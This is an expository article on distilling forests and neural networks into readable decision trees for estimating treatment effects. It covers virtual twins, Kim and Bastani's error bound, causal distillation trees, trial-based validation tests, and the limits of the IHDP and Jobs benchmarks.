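Forests and neural networks often estimate treatment effects more accurately than a single tree, but a doctor can't read them. Distillation is meant to keep some of that accuracy in a readable model. An analyst trains a complex model, the teacher, and then trains a simple one, the student, to reproduce the teacher's predictions. Patient records don't show how each patient would have fared under the treatment they did not get, but the teacher can predict it.

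### Virtual twins

*Subgroup identification from randomized clinical trial data* (Foster, Taylor and Ruberg, 2011) introduced a method of this kind for randomised trials, called "virtual twins". A random forest learns to predict outcomes from patients' characteristics and treatment. It then predicts each patient's outcome with and without the treatment, as if the patient had a twin in the other arm. If the forest gives a treated patient a 75% chance of recovery and the untreated twin 55%, the estimated effect is +20 percentage points. An ordinary regression tree then predicts these estimated effects from the patients' characteristics. The subgroup consists of patients in leaves where the predicted effect exceeds the trial's average effect by some margin, such as 5 points.

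The forest predicts a patient's outcome under the treatment they actually received using only the trees that were not trained on that patient. Otherwise the prediction would partly repeat the recorded outcome, including its noise.

Foster and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 1,000 patients, each with 15 characteristics. In one version, the treatment helped a quarter of the patients 13.9 points more than it helped the average patient, and in the other there was no such group.

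| | A real subgroup exists | No subgroup exists |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the method reports a subgroup | 93% | 75% |
| True extra benefit of the reported subgroup | 7.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Extra benefit estimated from the same data | 16.4 points | 12.4 points |
| The same after a correction for the search | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |

The correction in the last row uses simulated outcomes and resampling. The analyst draws new datasets from the trial's patients, repeats the whole search on each, and measures how far the resulting estimates exceed those from the original data for the same groups. The analyst then subtracts that excess. The corrected figure is close to the truth when there is a real subgroup, but still somewhat too high when there isn't one.

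Even when there was a real subgroup, the tree's top two levels used both of the characteristics that define the subgroup in only 51% of the trials. This share rose to 78% with 2,000 patients and fell to 19% with 400. When there was no subgroup, the tree still made splits in every trial, mostly on characteristics that predict recovery with or without the treatment.

Foster and colleagues also applied the method to a trial by the drug company Eli Lilly of 1,019 patients with a potentially fatal condition. The drug raised 28-day survival by 6.9 percentage points overall. Virtual twins found a subgroup of 233 patients with an apparent extra benefit of 17.9 points, but the correction reduced this to 4.7, with a standard error of 4.8. Foster and colleagues concluded that the trial gave insufficient evidence for the subgroup.

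Later users have not always corrected their estimates for the search that found the groups. *A serious game for children with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* reports a readable tree in which the game improved planning skills most in girls, and in boys with a low hyperactivity score and at least some symptoms of conduct disorder. The effect in these 73 children was 2.17 points on the planning scale, compared with 0.65 for all participants. However, the gap of 1.52 was estimated from the same children used to choose the groups, as in the third row of the table. *Predicting Treatment Responses in Patients With Osteoarthritis*, an analysis of two trials of the drug tanezumab, replaced the forest with boosted trees and did correct for the search.

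### Kim and Bastani's algorithm

Virtual twins came without a proof. In a trial, the forest is trained on similar patients in both arms, but in ordinary records the treated and untreated patients may differ. Only 20 of the invented hospital's 100 mild cases took the drug, so a teacher model has little data on how mild cases fare with it. Kim and Bastani designed their method for such records and proved a bound on the student's error. Their method has four steps.

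1. Learn a balanced representation $\Phi$. This is a function that turns each patient's characteristics into a new list of numbers, chosen so that the treated and untreated groups look as similar as possible.
2. Train the teacher, $f^*(x,t) = h^*(\Phi(x), t)$, to predict the outcome of a patient with characteristics $x$ under treatment $t$. In practice one neural network learns $\Phi$ and $h^*$ together.
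3. Make two copies of every patient, one with the treatment and one without, and label both with the teacher's predictions. The hospital's 200 patients become 400 rows. The teacher's prediction replaces the recorded outcome even for the treatment the patient received.
4. Fit a readable model $\hat f$ to these rows with any standard algorithm. Its estimate of the effect is $\hat f(x,1) - \hat f(x,0)$.

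The student uses the original characteristics, such as severity and age. A tree that split on the numbers in $\Phi(x)$ would have short rules, but a doctor could not interpret them.

### Why every patient appears under both treatments

In the doubled dataset, half the rows have the treatment and half don't, whatever the patient's characteristics, as if someone had tossed a coin for each patient. Kim and Bastani call this the RCT distribution, after randomised controlled trials.

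The doubling matters even when the teacher is perfect. Suppose the teacher has learned the hospital's four recovery rates exactly. Mild cases recover 90% of the time with the drug and 80% without it, while severe cases recover 40% and 30% of the time. The hospital wants the simplest student, which uses only whether the patient gets the drug. If the teacher labels each patient only under the treatment they received, 80 of the 100 treated rows are severe cases. The student learns 50% with the drug and 70% without it, so it again wrongly shows the drug doing harm. If every patient appears once with the drug and once without it, severe cases make up half the rows on each side. The student then learns 65% and 55%, which gives the correct effect of +10 points.

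Doubling doesn't add information about patients, though. Only 20 severe cases went without the drug, and the teacher's labels for the other 80 depend on what it learned from those 20.

### The error bound

The theorem uses two quantities. The imitation error $\epsilon_{f,f^*}$ is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predicted outcomes, averaged over patients and over both treatments equally. The other is the mean squared effect error, written $\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}$. The student's effect error is at most

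$$\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}(f) \;\le\; 8\,\epsilon_{f,f^*} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}(f^*).$$

To derive this, let $a$ be the student's prediction minus the teacher's with the treatment, and $b$ the same difference without it. Both depend on $x$. The student's error about the effect then has two parts:

$$\hat\tau_f(x) - \tau(x) = \big(a - b\big) + \big(\hat\tau_{f^*}(x) - \tau(x)\big).$$

For any two numbers, $(u+v)^2 \le 2u^2 + 2v^2$. Applying this to the two parts, and then again to $a - b$, gives

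$$\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}(f) \le 2\,E[(a-b)^2] + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}(f^*) \le 4\,E[a^2+b^2] + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}(f^*).$$

Since the imitation error gives each treatment half the weight, $E[a^2+b^2]$ is twice the imitation error, which produces the factor of 8.

With an imitation error of 0.05 and a teacher's effect error of 0.10, the bound is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Taking the square root, the student's typical error could be as large as 0.77 on the scale of the outcome. For a recovery rate, which lies between 0 and 1, that is almost no guarantee. To get a root error below 0.10 with a perfect teacher, the student would need an imitation error below 0.00125, or predictions within about 3.5 percentage points of the teacher's.

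The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the student is too high under one treatment and too low under the other. Errors in the same direction cancel in the subtraction. The hospital's one-question students illustrate how much difference this makes, again with a perfect teacher:

| The student's only question | Imitation error | Bound on effect error | True effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
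| Drug given? | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Severe? | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The student that splits on the drug misses every teacher prediction by 25 points, but it gets the drug's effect exactly right. The student that splits on severity is within 5 points of the teacher everywhere, but it predicts that the drug has no effect. A tree algorithm that minimises imitation error would split on severity.

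Imitating outcomes has this weakness when the goal is to learn effects. Severity explains far more of the variation in recovery than the drug does, so a shallow tree uses its few splits on severity. Virtual twins avoids the problem by fitting its tree to the predicted effects. In this example, the predicted effect is +10 points for everyone, so the tree would need no splits.

### What the hospital can check

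The teacher's own effect error needs a bound too, because nobody observes both outcomes of any patient. Kim and Bastani take one from a 2017 theorem by Shalit, Johansson and Sontag:

$$\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}(f^*) \;\le\; 2\Big(\epsilon_{\text{treated}} + \epsilon_{\text{untreated}} - 2\sigma_Y^2 + B_\Phi \cdot \text{IPM}\Big).$$

The first two terms are the teacher's mean squared errors in predicting the recorded outcomes of treated and untreated patients. The term $\sigma_Y^2$ is the part of the outcomes that no model could predict. The integral probability metric (IPM) measures how different the treated and untreated groups remain after the transformation $\Phi$. It is the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function in a chosen family can produce. The constant $B_\Phi$ converts this gap into the units of the error. Substituting this inequality into the earlier one gives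 the published theorem, with 8 times the imitation error plus 4 times the expression in brackets.

The imitation error is the easiest term to estimate. The hospital sets some patients aside, uses the teacher to predict their outcomes under both treatments, and compares the student's predictions with the teacher's. This requires no recorded outcomes. Estimating the teacher's prediction errors does, but only under the treatment each patient received. The hospital can also use held-out patients to estimate the distance between the groups. If the noise term is unknown, the hospital can drop it, which leaves a valid but looser bound.

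Kim and Bastani write that all the remaining terms can be estimated this way, but $B_\Phi$ is hard to estimate because it depends on how the teacher's expected error varies between patients, including under treatments they did not get. In practice, someone has to assume a value. An analyst also can't shrink the bound just by moving all patients closer together in the new representation. If the family contains functions of limited slope, the distance falls, but the error then changes more steeply between neighbouring patients and $B_\Phi$ rises to match. The proof also requires $\Phi$ to be invertible, so $\Phi$ can't merge patients who differ.

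No measurement can replace the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Consider again the hospital's network, trained without the severity column, and a student that copies its 50% and 70% predictions exactly. The imitation error is zero, and so is the distance between the two groups, because no recorded variable distinguishes them. The teacher's squared errors are 0.25 and 0.21, which an analyst would attribute entirely to unpredictable noise. The estimated bound is therefore zero, but both models are wrong about the drug's effect by 30 percentage points, which gives an effect error of 0.3² = 0.09.

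### Results on IHDP and Jobs

Kim and Bastani tested the method on two standard datasets. One of them, IHDP, covers 747 children from the Infant Health and Development Program, 139 of whom were treated, and records 25 characteristics of the children and their mothers. Its outcomes are simulated, so the true effects are known, but a method that does well on simulated outcomes may not do well on real ones. The table gives root effect errors averaged over 1,000 simulated versions.

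| Model | Trained on the teacher's labels | Trained directly on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, depth 3 | 4.462 | 4.930 |
| Tree, depth 6 | 3.668 | 4.305 |
| Honest tree, depth 6 | 3.694 | 4.086 |
| Boosted trees | 1.845 | 2.799 |
| Neural network (the teacher) | – | 0.926 |

Every type of model did better when trained on the teacher's labels. But the depth-6 tree closed only about a fifth of the gap between a directly trained tree and the teacher, and its error was still four times the teacher's. The teacher network's error can account for at most 0.93 of the tree's 3.67, so most of the error comes from the tree's imperfect imitation of the teacher, and a better teacher would hardly help. Boosted trees imitate the teacher much more closely, but they are too complex to read.

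The Jobs dataset combines a randomised trial of a training programme (297 treated people and 425 controls) with 2,490 untreated people from an observational study. The outcome is whether a person found a job. Nobody knows the true effects, so the test uses each model to decide whom to train and then estimates, from the randomised part, the share of people who would be left unemployed, with a lower share being better.

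Training on the teacher's labels improved ordinary trees from between 0.271 and 0.285 to 0.241, but made honest trees of depth 4 or more worse. The best model was an honest tree of depth 5 trained directly on the records, which scored 0.216, compared with 0.235 for the teacher. The difference is only about one standard error, but the result gives no reason to train a neural network first on this dataset. Kim and Bastani also could not reproduce the 0.21 that earlier work had reported for the same kind of network.

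A student model that learns only from a teacher's labels can't be expected to outperform the teacher. When trained to imitate the network, two simple kinds of regression matched its score exactly, and none of the trees grew beyond depth 3. The network had apparently learned something quite simple, so distillation had little to transfer.

### Causal distillation trees

In Kim and Bastani's method, each leaf contains an average of the teacher's predictions. If the teacher overestimates the effect for severe cases, so does the student. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2026) uses the teacher only to find the groups, then estimates the effects from real outcomes.

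The causal distillation trees method first splits the patients at random into a training part and an estimation part. It trains a teacher model on the training part and predicts a treatment effect for each patient there, using versions of the teacher that did not train on that patient. It then fits an ordinary decision tree to predict these effects from the patients' characteristics, and prunes the tree by cross-validation. Finally, it uses the estimation part to get an honest estimate of the effect in each leaf, as in an honest causal tree.

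The teacher can be any model that estimates effects, such as a causal forest. The method was developed mainly for trials, but for observational records, Huang and colleagues replace the simple difference between treated and untreated patients in each leaf with a regression that adjusts for recorded characteristics and weights patients by their chance of treatment. This version again assumes there is no unmeasured confounding.

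They recommend checking how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, since a poor match suggests that a tree is a poor way to represent the effects. They also recommend counting the treated and untreated patients in each leaf. The student's training data doesn't include who was treated, so the student can create a leaf in which everyone got the drug.

### When the tree finds the right groups

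The main theorem concerns the groups themselves. Suppose that one characteristic matters, such as age, and that the best way to divide patients into two groups is at a cutoff $s$. Huang and colleagues prove that the tree's cutoff $\hat s_n$ approaches $s$ as the number of patients $n$ grows:

$$|\hat s_n - s| \;\le\; C\,\big(n^{-r} + \delta_n^{\,q}\big), \qquad r = \frac{1}{2\alpha - 2\eta}, \quad q = \frac{2}{2\alpha - 1}.$$

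The inequality holds with high probability if the constant $C$ is large enough. The term $\delta_n$ bounds the teacher's root effect error, which must shrink to zero. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\eta$ describe how the effect behaves near the cutoff. If it changes smoothly with age, $\alpha = 2$ and $\eta = 1/2$, and the two terms are $n^{-1/3}$ and $\delta_n^{2/3}$. Halving the first term then takes eight times as many patients. If the effect jumps at the cutoff, $\alpha = 1$ and the terms are $n^{-1}$ and $\delta_n^2$, so doubling the number of patients halves the first. A smooth change makes the cutoff harder to locate, but misplacing it does less harm, because patients just on either side respond almost alike.

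Real groups usually involve several characteristics, so the tree has to choose the right questions as well as the right cutoffs. The theorem for this case assumes that, at every step, the best question about a relevant characteristic reduces the error by at least some fixed amount $\Delta > 0$ more than the best question about an irrelevant one. Under this separability assumption, the share of patients that the tree wrongly puts in a group or leaves out of it tends to zero. The bound on that share is larger when more conditions define the group or when $\Delta$ is smaller.

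Separability fails when characteristics matter only in combination. Suppose the drug adds 20 points for younger men and older women and nothing for anyone else, and the four groups are equally large. The average gain is then 10 points for men, for women, for younger patients and for older patients. Splitting on sex or age alone shows no difference in effect, so a greedy tree algorithm has no basis for choosing either split, even with unlimited data and a perfect teacher. Huang and colleagues note that algorithms that search for the best whole tree can work under weaker assumptions but require much more computation.

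The proofs also assume that the characteristics are independent of one another, which is rarely true of patients. The method's performance changed little in simulations where a relevant and an irrelevant characteristic had a correlation of up to 0.9.

Huang and colleagues also assume that the best split is unique. If the drug adds 10 points for everyone, no cutoff is better than any other. Cattaneo and colleagues proved that causal trees tend to cut off tiny groups when the effect is constant like this. Huang and colleagues say their assumption excludes this case, so the two results are compatible. But Huang and colleagues' result doesn't apply to a trial where the effect doesn't vary, and a hospital usually can't tell beforehand whether it is running such a trial.

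Pruning may not help much in that case, because cross-validation tests whether a split predicts the *teacher's* effects for other patients. If the teacher wrongly predicts a larger effect for older patients, it will do so for all of them, and a split on age will pass the test. In the virtual twins simulations, the tree split in every trial without a subgroup, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

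The estimation patients provide a better check. Huang and colleagues describe how to test, using only these patients, whether the effect is the same in every leaf. They also give a corrected estimate and confidence interval for the leaf with the largest estimated effect.

### How a teacher steadies the cutoffs

A patient's individual effect varies for reasons that the recorded characteristics don't capture. A good teacher smooths much of this variation away, and the student's cutoffs then depend less on which patients happened to enrol. Huang and colleagues calculate the gain for a smooth effect by comparing the student with a tree fitted to every patient's true individual effect. The variance of the cutoff changes by the factor

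$$\left(\frac{\text{variance of the teacher's errors}}{\text{variance of individual effects around } \tau(x)}\right)^{10/3}.$$

If the teacher's errors have half the variance of the individual differences, the factor is about 0.10. The calculation assumes that the teacher's errors are random noise with a mean of zero. If the errors instead run in the same direction for a whole group of patients, they can shift the cutoff without making it less stable.

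The student can find the right groups even when the teacher is wrong. Suppose the true effect jumps halfway along the range of an evenly spread characteristic, but the teacher fits a straight line. The best place to cut a straight line in two is also the middle, so the student finds the right cutoff. If the jump were a fifth of the way along, the student would still cut in the middle, and the cutoff would be wrong.

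### Choosing the teacher by stability

Huang and colleagues choose the teacher that leads to the most stable groups, because an analyst can't compare each teacher's predicted effects with the true ones. For each candidate, they draw two random resamples of the training patients together with their predicted effects, fit a tree of the same depth to each, and compare the groups. They repeat this 100 times and average the results.

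Their measure, the Jaccard subgroup similarity index, is based on pairs of patients. For each group in either tree, it takes the pairs that include a member of the group and are placed together by at least one tree, then calculates the share placed together by both. A pair counts twice if both patients are in the group. The index is the average over all groups and ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical groupings. Suppose one tree divides five patients into {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the other into {A, B} and {C, D, E}. Only patient C has moved, but the index is 0.375. Each group counts equally however small it is, so unstable tiny groups lower the score.

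The trees need a fixed depth because a teacher that predicted the same effect for everyone would otherwise produce a tree with no splits, which would be perfectly stable but identify no subgroups. In the simulations, teachers with a higher index usually led to more accurate estimates. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the index reflects variance but not bias, so a teacher that is consistently wrong can score well.

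The published algorithm is also limited because it trains each teacher once and resamples only the predictions. The index therefore measures how consistently a tree can summarise one fixed teacher, but not how much the teacher would change if it were trained on different patients. Repeating the whole procedure on new splits of the data is a more demanding test.

### Simulations and an HIV trial

Huang and colleagues simulated trials with 500 patients and 10 characteristics, two of which determined the treatment effect. Trees distilled from forest or boosting teachers identified the right characteristics and cutoffs more accurately than causal trees, virtual twins or linear models did. Causal trees and virtual twins often split on two characteristics that influenced the outcome but not the treatment effect, while the distilled trees mostly avoided doing so. Virtual twins had made similar splits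 in simulations by Foster and colleagues.

In one design, causal trees produced more groups as the sample size grew, while distilled trees settled on the correct number. Software defaults explain part of this difference, because causal trees were very sensitive to the pruning setting. But distilled trees still did better when the causal trees used the best pruning setting, which no analyst would know in practice, and when all trees had the correct depth.

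The true effects in the main simulations changed in steps at fixed cutoffs, as a tree's predictions do. A teacher based on smooth curves located the cutoffs poorly, and the stability index correctly ranked it last. Smooth true effects would have been a harder test for the trees.

The real example uses data from AIDS Clinical Trials Group Study 175, a randomised trial in people with HIV. The analysis covers 1,056 participants who received either zidovudine alone or zidovudine with zalcitabine. A good outcome meant avoiding death, AIDS and a drop of at least half in CD4 immune cell count. The combination raised the rate of good outcomes by 13 percentage points overall, with a standard error of 2.7.

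The tree, built using half the participants, groups people by CD8 cell count (CD8 cells are another kind of immune cell), body weight, and days of earlier antiretroviral treatment. People with a CD8 count below 810 who weighed less than 70.9 kg appeared not to benefit from the combination. Among those with higher CD8 counts, the groups with less earlier treatment gained 22 to 23 points. Huang and colleagues find this medically plausible, since long treatment can produce drug resistance and low weight can be a sign of advanced disease.

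The estimates for single groups are much less certain than the overall effect. A leaf with 100 of the 528 estimation patients would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a gain of 22 points there would be only about one standard error above the average of 13. There is better support for the tree's choice of characteristics. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the participants, CD8 count and weight appeared in more than 94% of the distilled trees, while no single characteristic appeared in more than 82% of the causal trees. But all these splits reuse the same 1,056 people, so we can't tell from them whether another trial would lead to the same tree.

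### Student or surrogate

Fitting a tree to a teacher's predictions works the same way whether the tree will replace the teacher or describe it. Moraffah and colleagues classify trees fitted to neural networks as post-hoc explanations because they assume that the network stays in use, which makes the tree a surrogate. If a hospital discards the network and treats patients according to the tree, the tree is a rule-based model.

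On IHDP, Kim and Bastani's depth-6 tree had a root effect error of 3.668 and the network had 0.926, so their estimated effects must typically differ by at least 2.7. If doctors followed the network and consulted the tree to understand it, the effects they read in the tree would often be quite different from those behind the recommendations. If they followed the tree, they would see exactly what the model computes, but its estimates for patients would have about four times the network's error.

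The imitation error in Kim and Bastani's theorem measures the tree's fidelity to the teacher network. It gives a guarantee about patients only when added to the network's own error. That guarantee covers the tree's effects whether the hospital uses the tree or just displays it, but it doesn't ensure that a displayed tree accurately describes the network for any particular patient.

Re-estimating the leaves, as causal distillation trees do, can make a tree a better guide to treatment but a worse description of the teacher model. Suppose the teacher predicts a gain of 5 points for everyone in a leaf, but the estimation patients in that leaf show a gain of 10. If the evidence from those patients is sound, changing the leaf's value to 10 makes the tree more accurate about the treatment's effect. If the teacher still makes the recommendations, however, the tree no longer shows the prediction they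 are based on.

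## Testing the learned rules before relying on them

Ordinary test accuracy measures how well a model predicts recorded outcomes, and it can miss treatment effects entirely. In the original 200-patient example, a tree that splits only on severity predicts recovery for mild cases and no recovery for severe ones, which is correct for 144 patients (72%). The full tree, which gets the drug's effect exactly right, makes the same 200 predictions and so also scores 72%. Scoring the effect directly would require each patient's outcome both with and without the drug, and the records contain only one of these.

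Researchers get around this either by comparing groups of patients in a randomised trial they did not use for training, or by simulating outcomes so that they know the true effects.

### Checking a two-leaf tree against a trial

Suppose the hospital has grown a tree from several thousand records. The tree predicts that the drug raises the recovery rate by 22 percentage points for patients under 65 and by 2 points for older patients. The hospital then runs a trial with 400 new patients.

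| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Effect | Standard error | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 70 of 100 | 54 of 100 | +16 | 6.8 | +22 |
| 65 and over | 50 of 100 | 56 of 100 | −6 | 7.0 | +2 |

The standard error for the younger group is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30/100 + 0.54 \times 0.46/100}$, or 6.8 points. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study*, propose dividing each gap between effect and prediction by its standard error, then adding up the squares:

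$$T = \left(\frac{16-22}{6.8}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{-6-2}{7.0}\right)^2 \approx 2.1.$$

If the tree is right, $T$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one per leaf. A value at least this large would then occur about 35% of the time, so the trial results are consistent with the tree.

However, a different tree that predicts +10 and 0 also passes, with $p = 0.47$, so the trial is too small to distinguish between the two. If the drug's side effects make it worthwhile only for gains above 15 points, the two trees lead to opposite decisions for everyone under 65.

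The test also treats the tree's predictions as fixed numbers. If the predicted 22 points also had a standard error of 7, the gap would have a standard error of about 10, and the test would reject correct trees too often. Cui and Yang's proof therefore requires far more records than trial patients.

The same 400 patients can answer other questions about the tree.

| Test | Result in this trial | Mistakes it can miss |
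|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope: do the leaves differ by as much as predicted? | 22/20 = 1.1 (standard error 0.5) | The same error in every leaf |
| Ranking: does the group ranked first gain more than average? | 16 against 5, an advantage of 11 (standard error 4.9) | Effects of the wrong size in the right order |
| Policy value: how many recover if doctors treat only the under-65s? | 63%, against 60% if they treat everyone and 55% if they treat nobody | Errors that don't change a decision |

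A calibration slope of 0 would mean that the drug works equally well in both leaves, and a slope of 1 that the leaves differ by exactly the predicted amount. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applies a test of this kind to a causal forest. It trains the forest on a random subset of an experiment's participants, tests it on the rest, and easily rejects the hypothesis that the effect is the same for everyone. The slope doesn't measure whether the overall level of the predictions is right, and here they average +12 against an observed +5. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) uses the term "mean calibration" for agreement between those two averages, and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for the predictions to be right at each level.

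Ranking tests suit a hospital that has to decide whom to treat first. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) defines a family of these tests that works for any ordering of patients, including one a doctor wrote by hand. The tests gave no significant evidence that treatment effects vary in SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, two trials of blood pressure treatment, but showed robust differences in a large marketing trial. A readable tree grown from either medical trial would still have had different effect estimates in its leaves.

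To estimate a policy's value, the analyst uses the treated patients in groups that the policy would treat and the untreated patients in the other groups. Here, half the patients have a recovery rate of 70% and the other half 56%. The policy's advantage over treating nobody is 8 points (standard error 3.4), but its advantage over treating everyone is only 3 points (standard error 3.5). So the trial supports giving the drug to younger patients, but provides little evidence for withholding it from older ones.

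A hospital with only one trial has to divide the trial's data between learning the rules and testing them. As *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) points out, a larger test portion gives narrower confidence intervals, but probably for a worse model.

### Finding out why a model fails

A model trained on records can fail such a test because of hidden confounding or because it estimates effects badly. Cui and Yang suggest also testing it on new records from the original source. If it fits those but not the trial, confounding is the likely cause. If it fits neither, the model is inadequate, and there may be confounding as well. The hospital's rule without the severity column would perfectly match the difference of −20 points in new records but fail in the trial.

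Cui and Yang tried their test on a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned 4,218 first-grade pupils to small or regular classes. They trained four kinds of model on 90% of the pupils and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. There was no confounding, but linear regression failed, with an average p-value below 0.0001, and so did a boosted-tree method, at about 0.02. Causal forests passed with an average of over 0.4, close to the 0.5 that a correct model should get. Cui and Yang then made class assignment in the training data depend on school characteristics that the models did not have. The average for causal forests dropped to 0.03 or less, and none of the four models averaged above 0.07.

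The test's sensitivity also depends on the choice of groups. In their simulations, it was highest when they grouped trial participants by the confounder missing from the records. A trial that measures frailty can therefore reveal more about the hospital's tree than one that records only age and severity.

### Simulated outcomes and the IHDP benchmark

Most papers that propose an effect model test it on simulated outcomes because they have no separate trial to use. The usual benchmark is IHDP, and *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) examines how it works.

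The original experiment randomly offered specialist care to premature infants with low birth weight. To imitate an observational study, the statistician Jennifer Hill removed the treated children with non-white mothers, leaving 139 treated children and 608 untreated ones. She kept their real characteristics $x$ but replaced their outcomes with simulated ones, whose averages without and with treatment are

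$$\mu_0(x) = \exp\big((x + A)\beta\big), \qquad \mu_1(x) = x\beta - \omega.$$

Here $A$ is a fixed offset and $\beta$ is a list of random weights, each of which has a 60% chance of being zero. The number $\omega$ makes the average effect among treated children equal to 4. Each version of the dataset has new weights.

If few weights are nonzero, the two curves run almost parallel and the treatment has nearly the same effect on every child, but if many are, the exponential dominates. Across 100 versions, the standard deviation of the effect ranges from 0.04 to 51.51. At the high end, the treatment does enormous harm to some children, which doesn't fit the original experiment's finding that it raised cognitive test scores. Models also make their largest errors in those versions, so the usual average over all versions mostly reflects the least realistic ones. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation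 for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) likewise concludes that IHDP scores depend strongly on a few of the hardest cases.

The formula also favours some methods. In an earlier comparison, a neural network called TARNet had a root effect error of 0.88, while causal forests had 3.8. Curth and colleagues changed the formula slightly so that the effect became a simple linear function of the children's characteristics, and causal forests then did best throughout. Under the original formula, forests had failed to fit the steepest part of the exponential, which covers only a few children. A single tree has the same weakness, because each leaf predicts one number. Much of the fourfold gap that Kim and Bastani found between their depth-6 tree and its teacher may therefore be due to this formula.

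IHDP cannot test for hidden confounding, because the simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics. It is also a poor test of whether a tree splits on the right characteristics. Every characteristic that influences the outcome in IHDP also changes the treatment effect, so a method that fails to distinguish between these two roles does not score worse. That failure is serious for a doctor who reads the rules to learn who benefits.

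Researchers still use the benchmark, including in *B-SLIM* (2026), which notes that all 100 versions contain the same children with the same treatment assignments. Running more versions therefore doesn't show how a method would perform on other children. Curth and colleagues discuss alternatives, such as adding simulated effects to real untreated outcomes or using each twin's outcome as the other's missing outcome, but consider all of them flawed.

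### The Jobs data

The Jobs dataset uses real outcomes. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training, and assigned places at random. The economist Robert LaLonde later replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys to test whether statistical adjustment could recover the experiment's result. In 1986 he concluded that it often could not. Jobs combines the men in his experimental sample with 2,490 men from one of those surveys.

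The two groups are very different. According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), the trainees were 25 years old on average and the survey men were 35. Seventeen percent of the trainees were married, compared with 87% of the survey men. The trainees earned about \$3,000 on average in 1975, and the survey men about \$19,000.

Imbens and Xu repeated LaLonde's exercise with modern methods. In the experiment, training raised the men's 1978 earnings by \$886. When they replaced the experimental controls with men from the survey, most estimates of this effect were negative, even after they dropped people without close counterparts in the other group.

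Results look better when a well-known subset of 185 trainees, whose 1974 earnings are on record, is compared with 15,922 men from a different survey. Several methods come close to the experimental benchmark of \$1,794, but the conditional effects are still far from the experimental estimates. A causal forest trained on the experiment estimated effects between −\$236 and \$3,817 for different trainees, while one trained with the survey controls gave −\$5,667 to \$7,102. Dropping people without counterparts narrowed the second range to between −\$2,877 and \$5,758 and brought the two sets of estimates roughly into agreement. An accurate average effect is therefore weak evidence that the effects in a tree's leaves are right.

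Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates the "effect" of a treatment on something it can't have changed. They used earnings in 1975, before the training began. The experimental data gave an estimate near zero, but every method that used survey controls found a large negative effect. The records may lack an important confounder, or the result may only show that 1975 earnings are a confounder, which the main analysis already adjusts for. A hospital can run the same check on its tree by comparing treated and untreated patients in each leaf on a measurement taken before treatment.

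The Jobs benchmark is easier than this exercise because its training data include the experiment's own untreated men. Its scores are unconfounded because they come from the randomised part of the data, but that part is small. Each of Kim and Bastani's test sets contains about 144 men from the experiment, of whom about 59 received job training. For a policy of giving everyone job training, the estimated unemployment rate would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Averaging over ten splits reduces this error only partly, since all of them reuse the same 722 men. A difference of two percentage points between models on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

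### How often records agree with trials

In a target trial emulation, medical researchers analyse records as if they were running a particular trial, with the same entry criteria, treatments and outcomes. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 106 comparisons between such an emulation and the trial it imitated, nearly all of them about drugs.

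The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.58. In 79% of the pairs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, compared with the roughly 95% expected if chance were the only source of disagreement. There was little bias overall, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. In the 62 pairs with the closest imitation of the trial's design, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% of the pairs agreed. Duke University's *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.94 for 16 closely emulated trials from a single project that used insurance claims.

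Disagreement between a trial and patient records doesn't always point to confounding. For example, some trials stop patients' existing medication when they start the new drug, which doctors seldom do in ordinary care, so the trial and the records describe different treatments. These comparisons are encouraging for careful analyses of average drug effects, but they don't cover effects in subgroups found by an algorithm, which the LaLonde data suggest are harder to estimate accurately.

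### Different trees from almost the same data

When a tree passes a test against a trial, many other trees may have passed too. Suppose the drug adds 30 points for the half of patients who have good kidney function and does nothing for the rest. Half the patients are under 65, and 90% of these have good kidney function, compared with 10% of the older patients. A tree that splits on kidney function predicts +30 and 0, which is exactly right. A tree that splits on age predicts +27 for the younger patients and +3 for the older ones.

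In a trial of 400 patients, noise would make age look like the better split roughly one time in six. Replacing a few patients can therefore change the tree's first split and every split below it. Huang and colleagues describe this instability as a main drawback of causal trees.

Statisticians call the collection of nearly equally good models the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a measure of error $L$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is

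$$R_\varepsilon = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

If $L$ is the mean squared effect error, the age tree is in the set when $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.0081. A real hospital can't calculate that error, so it has to estimate it, for example with Athey and Imbens's score for choosing splits, and use a tolerance at least as large as the estimate's noise.

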